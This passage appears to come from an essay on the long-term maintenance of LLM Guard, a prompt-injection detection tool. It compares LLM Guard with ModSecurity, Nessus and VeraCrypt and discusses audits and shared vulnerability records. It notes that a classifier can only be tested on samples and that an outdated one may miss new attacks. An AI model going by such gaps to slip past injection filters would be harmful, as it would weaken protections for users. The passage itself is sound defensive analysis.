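Expert users matter more than a tool's age in determining whether it survives abandonment. When Trustwave withdrew, OWASP already had people who wrote rules for ModSecurity every day. LLM Guard's typical user is an application developer who may never have trained a classifier. The Nessus case is a reason not to assume that some of LLM Guard's many users will volunteer to maintain it.

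Auditors would also find a successor to LLM Guard harder to check than VeraCrypt. They can check whether VeraCrypt implements a cipher correctly by comparing the code with a published standard. They could check LLM Guard's code in much the same way, but no standard defines every prompt injection. They can only test a successor's classifier on a sample of attacks, and the results may not hold for new ones.

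A shared vulnerability record could work for ordinary coding mistakes in LLM Guard. Whoever reports a mistake could name both the original and the fork, as Idrassi did, so that a single entry covers both. Like other advisories, the record wouldn't cover attacks that an outdated classifier misses.
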